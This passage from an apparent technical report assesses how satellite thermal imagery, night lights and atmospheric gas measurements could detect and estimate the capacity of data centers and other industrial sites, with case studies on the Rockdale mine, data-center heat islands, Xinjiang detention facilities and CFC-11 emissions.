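At most sites, Epoch AI estimates the power, infers the likely chips from the owner's purchases and the opening date, and calculates how many of those chips the power could supply, so the values in the table are not measurements of efficiency. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, for instance, it assumes a mix of two recent generations of Google's own chips. If that guess is wrong, the estimate of computing capacity will be wrong too, even if the power estimate is perfect.

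The effect could be large at a site that concealed its chips. If Horinger's 170 MW supplied chips as efficient as those at Abilene, its capacity would be about 210,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of Cottier and Bye's interval. Such chips are unlikely at Horinger, since Huawei's documents describe its own servers there. But an undeclared site would have no such documents, and smuggled chips would not appear in the owner's purchase records.

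According to the Federation of American Scientists, Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number, type and power consumption of chips are difficult to determine from satellite images. Counting coolers has since become a workable way to estimate power capacity, but the type of chip still has to come from other sources.

Efficiency also changes over time at a single site. Epoch AI gives every building at Google Omaha the same 79 MW of IT power. It estimates that the first building, opened in 2024, has 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, opened in 2026, has about 111,000. It projects about 401,000 for a fifth building expected in 2028, ten times as many as the first. If Google replaced the first building's chips with those expected in the fifth, at the same power, the site would gain about 360,000 H100-equivalents without more cooling capacity.

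## What does thermal infrared imagery show?

Thermal images can help show whether a site is in use, because equipment warms up when it runs. Counting coolers in an ordinary photograph gives a site's capacity, but an idle cooler looks much like a busy one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers, and Scher and Thiergart rated it highly feasible within a year for detecting data centers in use.

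Sharp thermal images can show which parts of a known site are warm, but images from the free satellites that cover the whole world are too coarse to distinguish most cooling equipment from its surroundings. No one appears to have published an independent test of how well a data center's power can be estimated from a thermal satellite image.

### From radiation to temperature

Every object emits infrared radiation, and a warmer object emits more. For a perfect emitter, the total is

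watts per square meter = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). A surface at 27°C, or 300 K, emits up to 459 watts per square meter, and warming it by one degree adds about 6 watts. A thermal sensor measures this radiation in one or more bands of wavelength, and software calculates the surface temperature that would have produced it.

Thermal infrared imagery shows the temperature of solid surfaces and water, not of the air. Sensor designers choose wavelengths at which air is nearly transparent, so the plume of warm air above a chiller hardly shows up. The image does show the warm metal of the coils, fans and casings, and any roof that the plume has heated.

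Real surfaces emit less than a perfect emitter, and the ratio is called emissivity. It is mostly above 0.9 for water, soil, plants and concrete, but can be below 0.3 for bare metal. A shiny metal roof emits little and reflects the cold sky, so it can appear far colder than it is. Even for ordinary materials, an error of 0.01 in the assumed emissivity shifts the calculated temperature by roughly half a degree.

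Clouds block thermal infrared radiation, and water vapor in clear air absorbs some of the radiation from the ground. The software for Landsat, a series of American mapping satellites, corrects for the water vapor with a model of the atmosphere. *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026) describes this correction and notes that cloudy pixels read cooler than the actual surface. A working site can therefore look idle if the software misses a thin cloud.

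Sunlight heats roofs and car parks during the day, often by more than a chiller would. It also reflects off them, which hardly matters at a wavelength of 11 micrometers, where Landsat measures, but does matter between 3 and 5 micrometers, the range used by the sharpest commercial satellites. At 4 micrometers, a surface at 27°C that reflects a tenth of the noon sunlight reflects about 40 percent as much radiation as it emits. However, emission at these shorter wavelengths is more sensitive to temperature, rising by about 4 percent per degree of warming, compared with 1.5 percent at 11 micrometers. The best time to measure in either range is a clear night just before dawn, when sunlit surfaces have had hours to cool.

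Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay in a narrow temperature range throughout the day because their chips run constantly. The computer rooms do stay in a narrow range, but satellites image the outside of the building. A dry cooler has to be warmer than the air to shed heat, so at the same load it will be much hotter on a summer afternoon than at night. The temperature difference between the cooler and the air should be steadier. An analyst would need several images a day and local weather records to measure it.

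### The satellites

The table compares four sources of thermal images. ECOSTRESS is a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, VIIRS is a sensor on American weather satellites, and the HotSat satellites belong to SatVu, a British company. The last column gives the warming each would record in the worked example below.

| Source | Thermal band (micrometers) | Pixel width | Revisit | In orbit | Example signal |
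|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 10.6–12.5 | 100 m | 16 days each, 8 together | Since 2013 and 2021 | 0.2°C |
| ECOSTRESS | 8–12.5 | About 70 m | A few days, at varying hours | Since 2018 | 0.4°C |
| VIIRS | 3.7–12, plus shorter infrared for very hot sources | 375–750 m | Twice a day per satellite | First satellite in 2011 | About 0.01°C or less |
| HotSat | 3–5 | 3.5 m | When a customer orders an image | HotSat-2 in service, HotSat-3 sending first images | About 20°C |

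SatVu has had little time to build a record. HotSat-1 launched in June 2023 and stopped working that December (eoPortal, *Satellite Vu*). The company launched its replacement, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026 (SatVu, 2026) and opened it to customers in late June (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026). It released the first HotSat-3 images in early December (SatNews, *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises*, 2026).

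SatVu therefore had no working satellite for more than two years, during which companies built many of the largest AI data centers. Before-and-after images of those sites at 3.5 meters are therefore mostly unavailable. The company says a future constellation could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK, but two satellites can do so far less often. Another commercial pair, SkyBee-1 and SkyBee-2, went into orbit in 2025, according to the European Space Agency.

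### A warm exhaust in a large pixel

Suppose a data center's exhaust equipment covers 100 square meters and is 20°C warmer than everything around it. A Landsat thermal pixel covers 10,000 square meters, so the equipment fills 1 percent of it. The average temperature of the pixel rises by

20°C × 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2°C.

*HeatMat* (2026), which compares simulated street temperatures in Detroit with a Landsat image, puts the accuracy of Landsat temperatures at about 3°C, or 15 times the 0.2°C signal. Analysts can detect smaller differences between neighboring pixels in the same image because those pixels share many of the same errors. But roof and grass can easily differ by several degrees even where there is no data center, so a 0.2°C difference would still be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. A HotSat pixel covers only about 12 square meters, so the same equipment would fill about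 eight pixels, which would show nearly the full 20°C.

The signal grows with the area of the equipment. If coolers filled half of a Landsat pixel, the pixel's average temperature would rise by 10°C, which would be obvious. The largest AI sites have long rows of coolers beside every hall, so Landsat can probably detect some of them on a cold night. It is much less likely to detect a 10 MW site with a few chillers.

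Landsat imagery has shown at least one data center, QTS Atlanta 1, as warmer than its surroundings. Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway of the University of Wisconsin-Madison present the image, based on data from January to June 2022, in a poster published by HAQAST, a NASA program that applies satellite data to air quality and health. They interpret the warmth as excess heat from the facility. However, Landsat normally passes in the morning, when the sun has already begun to warm large roofs. Without a similar image of an ordinary warehouse, it's hard to say how much of the warmth came from the servers.

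### The Rockdale mine

SatVu's best-known image of a computing site shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company released it on 17 December 2025, but HotSat-1 probably took it in 2023, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu didn't name the mine. The article points to Riot Platforms' mine, which it describes as the largest in the US, consuming 700 MW. That is a reasonable guess, but Bitdeer also has a large mine there.

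At 3.5 meters per pixel, the image shows the rooftop chillers separately from the transformers and electrical yards. SatVu says this makes clear which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. Transformers lose some of the power passing through them as heat, so a warm one is almost certainly carrying current. An analyst could use such an image to check a claim that a whole campus was running, and would have reason to doubt it if half of the transformers were as cool as the ground.

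SatVu's description gives no temperatures or estimate of the mine's power. Someone unfamiliar with the site would have learned from the image that it had active electrical and cooling equipment, but not that its computers were mining bitcoin. The image's age also limits its use as a demonstration, since a buyer who wants warning of a buildup needs recent images, preferably a series.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that thermal images can show when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. This is plausible because equipment warms up when it is switched on. The CIA's infrared flight over Lanzhou likewise established that the enrichment plant was running, though not how much uranium it produced. But SatVu doesn't list any start dates that it detected and later confirmed, or report how many it got wrong.

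Other claims in the same document are doubtful. SatVu offers round-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather", but its satellites cannot monitor sites through cloud. A data center that lets its cooling water run warm needs less refrigeration, so a campus that runs hotter than others can be more efficient, although SatVu says it is less efficient.

HotSat-2's first published images included the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba. The satellite photographed it on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced the first refined products from domestic crude, according to ADS's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2* (2026). SatVu released the image on 7 May, ten days after the announcement, so the case shows that the satellite captured the refinery shortly before the news, but not that an analyst could have predicted it.

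### From temperature to power

To estimate a data center's power from an image, an analyst has to know how much heat its coolers are removing. For a cooler that blows air, the formula is

heat removed = air flow × heat capacity of air × temperature rise.

Removing 1 MW of heat with air that warms by 10°C takes about 100 kg of air a second. Twice as much air with the same temperature rise removes 2 MW. Modern fans change speed with the load, so a cooler can remove much more heat without getting much hotter. A cooling tower's heat output is even harder to estimate from a thermal image, because much of the heat leaves in water vapor that need not be hot.

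Cooling equipment releases very little of its heat as radiation. When 100 square meters of equipment warms from 27 to 47°C, it emits at most about 13 kW more. Three large air-cooled chillers might occupy the same area and together remove around 5 MW, so the extra radiation is about 0.3 percent of the heat. The analyst has to infer the rest from assumptions about fans and airflow.

Thermal images can give good power estimates on a laboratory bench. In *Component-wise Power Estimation of Electrical Devices Using Thermal Imaging*, Herglotz, Grosche and colleagues (2023) photographed circuit boards with cheap infrared cameras and estimated the power of individual components with a mean error of 10 percent for components that drew more than 300 milliwatts. The method relies on knowing where each component is in the image. Analysts can also identify chillers from above, but estimating their power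 from orbit is harder because the images are taken through the whole atmosphere and the chillers' fan speeds are unknown.

A useful test would compare a year of night images of one data center with its metered power. If the temperatures tracked the load after allowing for the weather, analysts could at least follow changes in power use at that site. They would need to repeat the test at sites with other cooling designs before trusting the method where they have no metered data. Until someone does this, counting coolers is the better way to estimate how much power a site can use, and thermal images are best used to show which coolers are on.

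### The dispute over heat islands

Marinoni and colleagues reported in March 2026 that data centers warm the land for kilometers around them. Such warming would make thermal satellites far more useful for finding data centers, but the heat-per-area calculation at the start of this report showed that waste heat was much too small to cause it. In November, a study of sites near Tokyo found almost no such warming. The two studies used different methods to look for it.

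Marinoni and colleagues started with a database of more than 11,000 data centers and kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas. They took ground temperatures from MODIS, a NASA satellite sensor, on a grid of 500-meter squares and removed the seasonal pattern. For each site they then calculated

rise = temperature in a given month − average over the months before opening.

The average rise at opening was 2.03°C against a one-year baseline, 2.07°C against a five-year baseline and 2.12°C against a ten-year baseline. Gradual warming from climate change or spreading suburbs would have produced a noticeably larger rise against the ten-year baseline than against the one-year baseline, so the cause of the reported jump was sudden.

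The study compared each site only with its own past. It had no control sites, meaning similar places without a data center, so it could not show whether temperatures there had jumped as well. The rises ranged from 0.3°C to 9.1°C, so no site was cooler than its baseline when it opened. This is odd, because weather alone can make one month's ground temperature differ from the usual value by a degree or more, and among thousands of sites some should have opened in a cold month. That gives some reason to suspect the data processing.

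Marinoni and colleagues cite regional trends in support, including a rise of about 2°C over twenty years in Mexico's Bajío, which has many data centers. This is weak evidence because the Bajío covers tens of thousands of square kilometers, and a slow rise over two decades does not match a jump in the month a building opens.

The later study, whose lead author is Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation, appeared in *Environmental Research Letters*. Harper (2026) summarizes it for the journal's publisher in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*. Jing's team used 13 years of thermal images to follow 12 data centers built between 2011 and 2025 in Japan's largest data center hub. The team compared the data centers with control sites and analyzed day and night separately.

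| | Marinoni and colleagues | Jing's team |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 8,472 worldwide | 12 near Tokyo, with further tests in dry and continental climates |
| Compared with | The same place before opening | Control sites |
| Day and night | Combined | Separate |
| Change at the site | 2.07°C warmer | 1.8–2.2°C cooler by day, negligible change at night |
| Change over several kilometers | 1°C warmer at 4.5 km, some warming to 10 km | Less than 0.3°C warmer at night |

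If servers were warming the land by 2°C, the warming should have been clearest at night, when servers keep running but the sun's effect has faded. Jing's team found some warming at night in the dry and continental climates, but it appeared during construction, before the servers were installed, and it matched the warming around ordinary commercial buildings such as warehouses. They also calculated that warming as large and widespread as the earlier study reported would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release.

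The daytime cooling near Tokyo is surprising, and it complicates the argument by critics such as Judge that roofs and car parks explain the earlier result. The new roofs there reflected more sunlight than the cropland and fields they replaced, so the ground cooled. *Freight footprints and urban heat islands* found that warehouses and similar buildings instead raised the average ground temperature over a year by about 0.25°C. New buildings can evidently warm or cool a site, depending on their materials and what was there before. The satellite measurements may also exaggerate the cooling near Tokyo if the new roofs are bare metal and the software still uses the emissivity of a field.

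I find the Tokyo result much more convincing on waste heat, even though it covers far fewer sites, because it has controls and separates night from day. It doesn't explain why Marinoni and colleagues found a jump when sites opened. They may have made a processing error, but nobody seems to have identified one. Applying the Tokyo method to a large sample of their sites would help.

Neither study rules out warm air close to a building. Jing's team accept that air may warm by less than 1°C within a few hundred meters of concentrated vents in dry climates, which agrees with the average warming Arizona State University reported downwind of the Phoenix sites. The Phoenix researchers plan to measure at more times and in more kinds of weather.

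In August 2026, researchers told CBS News for *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?* that people in Slough were probably feeling heat from the town's large cluster of data centers. Residents had complained of spots above 36°C during a heatwave in June. Testing whether the data centers were responsible would require comparing air temperatures upwind and downwind of them at the same time, as the Phoenix team did.

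A coarse thermal map will not lead an observer to an individual hidden data center. In Tokyo, night warming around a whole cluster was less than 0.3°C, a tenth of Landsat's stated error. If a finished building makes the ground warmer at night even while empty, an analyst could also mistake it for a working data center.

### Flares, furnaces and warm water

Steelworks, refineries and cement plants are far easier to detect because emission rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. A gas flare at 1,800 K is six times as hot as ground at 300 K, so it can emit up to 1,296 times as much radiation per square meter.

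The contrast is even greater at short wavelengths. At 1.6 micrometers, the ground emits almost nothing, while a hot flame is near its peak emission. On a dark night, one square meter of flame at 1,800 K would be about 100,000 times as bright at that wavelength as all the ground in a 750-meter VIIRS pixel. The chillers in the earlier example are a hundred times larger than this flame but would be too cool to detect at 1.6 micrometers.

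The Earth Observation Group at the Colorado School of Mines uses this contrast in VIIRS Nightfire, a system that searches each night's images for hot sources. It calculates a source's temperature from its relative brightness at several wavelengths, then uses the temperature and total brightness to calculate the area of the hot surface. According to HAQAST, the group monitors more than 20,000 sites every night and keeps separate catalogs for gas flares and other infrared emitters. The poster shows a record of temperature, radiance and flared gas from 2012 to 2021 for a liquefied natural gas plant in Freeport, Texas.

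Temperature helps distinguish these industries. Flares usually burn at well over 1,500 K, whereas most exposed hot surfaces at steelworks and cement plants are cooler. Blast furnaces release molten iron and slag in batches, and a cement kiln is a long steel tube whose outer shell can reach a few hundred degrees Celsius. VIIRS can detect the hotter and larger of these sources, and if a known one disappears for weeks of clear nights, the plant has probably stopped. But a roof over the hot metal can hide much of the signal, so a weak reading doesn't always mean low production.

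A data center with its own gas turbines has hotter parts than one on grid power. Aerial thermal images of the Colossus data center in Memphis showed which turbines were running. But turbine exhaust is cooler than a flare, and most of a turbine's heat leaves in the exhaust gas rather than radiating from an exposed surface, so VIIRS would be much less likely to detect a turbine than a flare.

Power stations that draw cooling water from a river or the sea release it as a warm plume that can show up in thermal images. A nuclear plant that generates 1 GW of electricity typically discards about 2 GW of heat. If it warms the water by 10°C, it has to pump about 48 cubic meters a second. The warm water spreads over the surface and can cover a square kilometer or more, enough to fill 100 Landsat thermal pixels. Water has a high and nearly uniform emissivity, so a plume only a degree or two warmer than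 its surroundings can stand out. Analysts watch for warm discharge at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site as a sign that a reactor is operating.

A data center that released its heat into a river or lake could leave the same kind of plume. At 1 GW, it would discard about half as much heat as the nuclear plant. Most data centers use air or evaporation instead, so they leave no plume in the water, and thermal satellites can detect only the warm metal of their coolers.

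## What do lights at night show?

A floodlit yard is easier to see from space than a warm chiller, because most land emits almost no visible light at night. Economists use night images to estimate economic growth where official figures are poor, and researchers have used them to date the construction of detention camps. Light is much weaker evidence of computing, because a data center needs few lamps. No published study appears to measure the night light of data centers or chip plants.

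### How the sensor measures light

VIIRS, the weather-satellite sensor that detects gas flares, also has a day/night band for faint light, from green to near infrared (0.5 to 0.9 micrometers). The satellite passes over at about 1:30 am, and each measurement covers a square about 742 meters across. Stargate Abilene would fill about six of these squares.

NASA processes the readings into a set of maps called Black Marble. Wang, Román and colleagues (2024), in *Black Marble User Guide (Collection 2.0)*, give the full calculation. Leaving out a correction for light that bounces between the ground and the air, it is

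light from lamps = (light at the satellite − light scattered by the air) ÷ share that gets through the air − reflected moonlight.

Moonlight is present for about half of the lunar cycle. The software uses about 16 days of daytime images to work out how each patch of ground reflects light in different directions. It then combines this with the moon's position and brightness to estimate how much moonlight to subtract.

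Cloud hides or blurs the lights, so the software can replace a cloudy reading with the latest good one. It also records the age of that reading, and an analyst who ignores this could mistake an old reading for a current one. Snow makes a town look brighter because it reflects more lamplight upward, so the monthly and yearly maps keep snowy and snow-free nights separate. They also separate overhead views from slanted ones, since a dense city center can look much brighter from above.

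The sensor can detect very faint light. One night in March 2017, a team in Puerto Rico shone about 16 watts of light onto a 30-square-meter reflecting target in open farmland. They expected a reading of about 0.45 nanowatts per square centimeter per steradian, the standard unit for these images. Black Marble gave 0.43 after they subtracted the background. The monthly and yearly maps would have shown the site as dark, because they set anything below 0.5 to zero.

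### The switch to LEDs

White LEDs emit a strong blue peak at about 0.45 micrometers, just outside the day/night band. The sodium streetlights they replace emit mostly yellow and orange light, which the band covers. When a city switches to LEDs, the satellite can therefore record a drop in light that is partly or wholly false.

In Tucson, Arizona, the satellite recorded a 20 percent drop in light after the city converted its streetlights to LEDs. *Skyglow Changes Over Tucson, Arizona, Resulting From A Municipal LED Street Lighting* (2018) calculates that the sensor underestimates white LED light by a factor of 1.16. Correcting for this reduces the drop to about 7 percent (0.8 × 1.16 = 0.93). The correction treats all the remaining light as LED light, so the true drop was probably between the two figures.

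The VIIRS satellite sensor can even miss an increase in brightness. *Changes in night sky brightness after a countywide LED retrofit* (2021) reports that the night sky in Chelan County, Washington, grew brighter after an LED conversion, but VIIRS did not register the change. *Monitoring transition* (2019) models several scenarios for replacing sodium lamps with LEDs. The predicted VIIRS signal falls in all of them, including some in which the sky does not darken.

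A factory that replaced all its sodium lamps with equally bright LEDs would appear about 14 percent dimmer by Tucson's factor (1 ÷ 1.16 = 0.86). An observer could easily mistake that for a cut in production. A new data center probably has LEDs from the start, so its brightness trend would be more reliable, but it would look slightly too faint compared with an older site.

### Lights and economic growth

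Much of the economic research relies on DMSP, an older American military system designed to detect clouds. The table compares it with later sensors. Most of the details come from *Limits to Measuring Rural Economic Activity and Household Well-being from Space* (Gibson, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Sensor | Width of each measurement | Local time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMSP (US) | 5 km | Evening at first, about 3:30 am in later years | 1992–2021 |
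| VIIRS (US) | 742 m | 1:30 am | Since 2012 |
| Luojia-01 (China) | 130 m | 9:30 pm | From 2018 |
| SDGSAT-1 (China) | 10 m, or 40 m in color | About 9 pm | Since 2021 |

Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, compared DMSP light with official gross domestic product (GDP) in 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. They removed lasting differences between countries, along with changes that affected every country in the same year. For small changes, the relationship that remained was

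percentage change in GDP = 0.277 × percentage change in light.

The standard error was 0.031, giving a 95 percent interval of about 0.22 to 0.34. A country whose lights brightened by 10 percent would have grown by just under 3 percent, on average. Also removing each country's own trend, to isolate good and bad years, lowered the estimate to 0.180 (standard error 0.036). For growth over the whole period from 1992–93 to 2005–06, the estimate was 0.320 (standard error 0.037).

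These estimates describe the average well but predict individual countries poorly. Lights explained only 21 percent of the variation in GDP that remained after the country and year adjustments. Henderson and colleagues' preferred estimate is that light in low- and middle-income countries grows 1.15 percent for each percent of true economic growth. Their figures imply that only about 36 percent of the variation in long-run light growth comes from economic growth, so most of an unexpected jump in a country's light probably has some other cause.

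The amount of light at night depends partly on what an economy produces. Henderson and colleagues point out that extra steel production adds more visible light than extra software production. They excluded Equatorial Guinea because nearly all of its light came from gas flares, which can outshine all other sources.

Night lights are a noisy measure of economic growth, but they can still help where official figures are also poor. Myanmar reported average growth of 10.0 percent a year over the period, while the estimate from its lights was 3.3 percent. Henderson and colleagues gave the two figures nearly equal weight and estimated growth at 6.5 percent.

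Even with improved sensors, lights at night measure an economy's size much better than its short-term growth. *VIIRS Nighttime Lights in the Estimation of Cross-Sectional and Time-Series GDP* (2019) found that VIIRS lights explained about 89 percent of the variation in the size of US metropolitan economies, but only 2 percent of the variation in their growth. Across states, lights explained 61 percent of the variation in size and 13 to 18 percent of the variation in growth over one or two years.

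The link between lights and growth also varies by place and sector. *What Can We Learn from Nighttime Lights for Small Geographies?* (2022) found that lights in the US and Germany respond less to growth where the economy is already large or the population is dense. An expansion on the edge of a rich city would probably be harder to detect than the same expansion in a poor, dark region. *Nighttime Lights and County-Level Economic Activity in the United States* (Gibson and Boe-Gibson, 2021) compared lights with GDP in more than 3,100 counties and found no relationship between changes in light and changes in farm output, though it did find one for other sectors.

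Gibson and colleagues found that sharper sensors did not consistently predict economic activity better in rural China, but did locate lights much more precisely. In fields 3 km from the center of Xiyang village, the two Chinese sensors recorded 7 percent as much light as at the center, while Black Marble recorded 67 percent. The sharper sensors would therefore be much better for separating a campus from a nearby town, though SDGSAT-1 returns only every 11 days.

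### Checking official growth figures

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used lights at night to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. He first measured the normal relationship between growth in lights and growth in official GDP in democracies with reliable statistics. In autocracies, official GDP rose by more for the same increase in light. Martinez estimated from this gap that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. At that rate, an autocracy whose economy grew by 6 percent would report about 8.1 percent.

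The gap may instead arise because autocracies use light differently. An earlier version of the paper, Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), reports that economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanization and electrification do not explain it. Those checks help but may not be enough, because the relationship between light and GDP varies even among regions of the US and Germany, where the statistics are excellent, and national averages can hide such differences.

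The gap was wider in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. A permanent difference in how an economy uses light would not produce that pattern.

Martinez also found that autocracies mainly inflated figures for public investment and government consumption and avoided inflating trade figures, which outsiders can check, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*. This pattern is consistent with manipulation, but it would also appear if autocracies really do grow more through state spending and that spending adds little light.

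The 35 percent figure is an average, and data on lights are too noisy to prove that a particular government lied about a particular year. The method also tests for overstated growth, whereas a government hiding a buildup would understate its growth. That understatement would be visible in the lights data only if the hidden plants were bright.

### Detention sites in Xinjiang

By mid-2019, Chinese officials were suggesting that most of the detention facilities for Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang, in western China, had stopped operating. Eric Robinson and Sean Mann of RAND, an American research organization, used nighttime lights to examine when the facilities had grown and whether they had closed.

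In *Investigating the Growth of Detention Facilities in Xinjiang Using Nighttime Lighting*, Robinson and Mann (2021) began with 380 known or suspected sites that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had located. They took monthly VIIRS images and averaged the light within 200 meters, 500 meters or 1 km of each site's center, depending on its size and neighbors. They divided each value by the site's level in January 2018 and smoothed the series with a ten-month double moving average. They counted a site as growing if its smoothed light rose steadily for six months.

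The number of growing sites increased from 75 in January 2016 to 277 in January 2018, then fell to 69 by May 2020. Between 2016 and early 2019, 69 percent of the sites began a major period of growth. These periods lasted 27 months on average and ended with light at nearly five times its starting level. Daytime images of the example sites generally showed construction during the growth periods, but smoothing the monthly light readings blurs the dates. For example, the smoothed series for a center in Turpan Prefecture began rising a few months before the rapid increase in the monthly readings.

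The method works best for isolated sites. A circle with a radius of 200 meters covers 0.13 square kilometers, less than a quarter of the area covered by one VIIRS measurement, so neighboring sites may produce much of the light credited to a small site. Robinson and Mann divided the images into 30-meter pixels by interpolation, but interpolation cannot restore detail the sensor never recorded. They also did not compare the sites with ordinary new buildings, which would have shown how much of the brightening came from general development.

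The choice of sites may also have exaggerated the average growth. ASPI had found the facilities using night lights, along with satellite images and documents, so those that brightened may have been more likely to be listed. This matters less for the timing, because the surge was so concentrated and other evidence also pointed to a campaign in those years.

Robinson and Mann (2021) concluded in *Have Any of Xinjiang's Detention Facilities Closed?* that more than 87 percent of the sites were still active, contrary to the official account. Amnesty International's *The debate around the evolution of the internment camp system* compares this RAND study with ASPI's study of satellite images. RAND found significant dimming at 51 sites, while ASPI judged that 70 had closed or reduced their security. The counts are similar but do not measure quite the same thing, because a site can lose its watchtowers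 and keep its lights on.

RAND Europe later used night-time lights to track 79 detention sites in Tibet, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Similar to Recent Observations in Xinjiang*. Here too, the researchers already knew about the facilities. A search for unknown sites by their lights would also have picked up every new school, factory and housing estate.

### What a data center would add

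A data center's outdoor lamps should be easy to detect on dark farmland. Suppose a site has 100 floodlights, each casting 40 watts of light on ground that reflects a fifth of it. About 800 watts would go back up, roughly 60 times as much as from the target in Puerto Rico. If all of that light came from within one VIIRS square, the reading would be nearly 30 units, far above the 0.5 cutoff.

But those floodlights would use only about 10 kW, a ten-thousandth of the power of a 100 MW site. The computer halls have few or no windows, and few people work there at night. The operator could switch on every server without changing the reading, and a warehouse with a similarly lit yard would look the same.

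A chip plant would probably be brighter because it has more night-shift staff and larger car parks. But its production happens indoors, so the light would depend more on the size of the site than on how many chips it made.

Construction may produce more light than operation if crews work through the night under floodlights. The site could then dim just as its computers start running, which would mislead an observer who expected light to follow activity. Robinson and Mann saw a similar decline in light at the Turpan center when construction began to slow. VIIRS can record night work only if the floodlights are on at 1:30 am.

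Sentinel-2's daytime images already show construction in much finer detail, so lights would help little in dating a known project. They could be evidence that crews were working at night. They might also help to identify sites with their own power. HAQAST shows Black Marble images of Houston before and during the blackout of February 2021. A campus that stayed lit in such a blackout would probably have generators or batteries, but a hospital would too, so the lights alone would not reveal the type of site.

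Researchers could measure this without new satellites. Epoch AI has already used daytime images to date the construction of many large data centers. Researchers could compare the monthly brightness of those sites at night with that of warehouses of similar size, built nearby at about the same time. If both groups brightened and dimmed in the same way, an observer could use lights to find large new buildings but would need other evidence to tell which ones held computers.

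## What do gases and wastewater reveal?

Factories give off much the same light and heat whatever they make, but some gases come from only a few industrial processes. In 2018 and 2019, atmospheric chemists used one such gas, which had no legal new source, to trace banned production to eastern China from measurements made hundreds of kilometers away. Chip plants are much harder to find this way because smelters and screen makers release the same gases. A data center that buys its power from the grid releases almost nothing on site.

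### Running the wind backward

An instrument on a clifftop records how much of a gas is in the air but not where it came from. To find the source, researchers combine many readings with a model of the winds, a technique called inverse modeling.

Arnold, Manning and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia*, applied it to two gases that chip plants release. Their readings came from Gosan, a station on the South Korean island of Jeju, about 100 km south of the mainland and 500 km from Shanghai. The instrument there samples the air every 130 minutes. For each hour, a computer model releases 5,000 imaginary particles at the station and follows them backward through the recorded weather for 30 days. Wherever the particles pass within 40 meters of the ground, the air could have picked up emissions. The result is a map of how strongly a release in each area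 would affect the reading:

reading = background + sum over all areas of (emissions × effect per tonne at the station).

The background is what the air contained before it entered the region. Arnold and colleagues estimated it from a station on Ireland's Atlantic coast and adjusted it for the direction the air came from. One reading cannot determine the emissions of many areas, but there are about 4,000 readings a year, taken under different winds. The computer starts with a rough guess based on industry data and searches for the emissions that best fit the readings.

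The main difficulty is telling a small nearby source from a large distant one. Suppose emissions of 1,000 tonnes a year from a nearby area add 2 parts per trillion to the reading, while the same amount from a distant area on the same wind adds 0.5. An extra 2 parts per trillion could then mean 1,000 tonnes from nearby or 4,000 from far away. Only measurements from days when the wind crosses one area and misses the other can distinguish them.

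Arnold and colleagues probably ran into this problem. They estimated that China released 4,000 to 4,700 tonnes of carbon tetrafluoride (CF4) a year in five of the eight years they studied, but 8,250 tonnes in 2012. That would have been 74 percent of the world's emissions, and global measurements showed no such jump. They judged the 2012 figure very likely spurious and suspected that the model had placed nearby emissions too far away. A second station on the other side of the source region would have helped.

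The maps are also coarse. The smallest area that Arnold and colleagues allowed was about 3,300 square kilometers, larger than Luxembourg. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* uses squares between half a degree and 12 degrees wide, with the smallest where the station is most sensitive. Arnold and colleagues also had to assume that each area's emissions were constant over a calendar year, so a plant that opened in June would appear as a slightly higher annual average.

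Changes in emissions can be harder to measure than totals. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* estimates that eastern China's annual emissions of HCFC-141b, which also damages the ozone layer, rose by 1,000 tonnes between 2017 and 2020, but the uncertainty range runs from a fall of 2,900 tonnes to a rise of 3,800. Global annual emissions rose by about 3,000 tonnes, so eastern China could account for all of the increase or none of it.

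### The CFC-11 case

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol to end its production by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but those emissions should shrink as less of the gas remains in the foam.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the decline in the atmosphere had slowed by half. The concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They calculated emissions from the balance between what enters the atmosphere and what sunlight destroys:

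emissions = yearly change + amount in the air ÷ lifetime.

With a concentration of about 250 parts per trillion and a lifetime of 57.5 years, CFC-11 breaks down in the atmosphere at about 4.35 parts per trillion a year. If its concentration falls by only 2.1 parts per trillion a year, emissions must be replacing the other 2.25, which is about 54,000 tonnes a year. Emissions averaged that amount in 2002–2012. For 2014–2016, Montzka and colleagues estimated 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000.

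Simulations suggested that changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere, where most CFC-11 is destroyed, might account for as much as half of this apparent increase. But the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50 percent, and no simulation with constant emissions reproduced that. In autumn air reaching Hawaii from eastern Asia, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with other industrial gases, which it had not done before 2013. Old foam was an unlikely source because it would have had to leak about twice as fast as it did 15 years earlier. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

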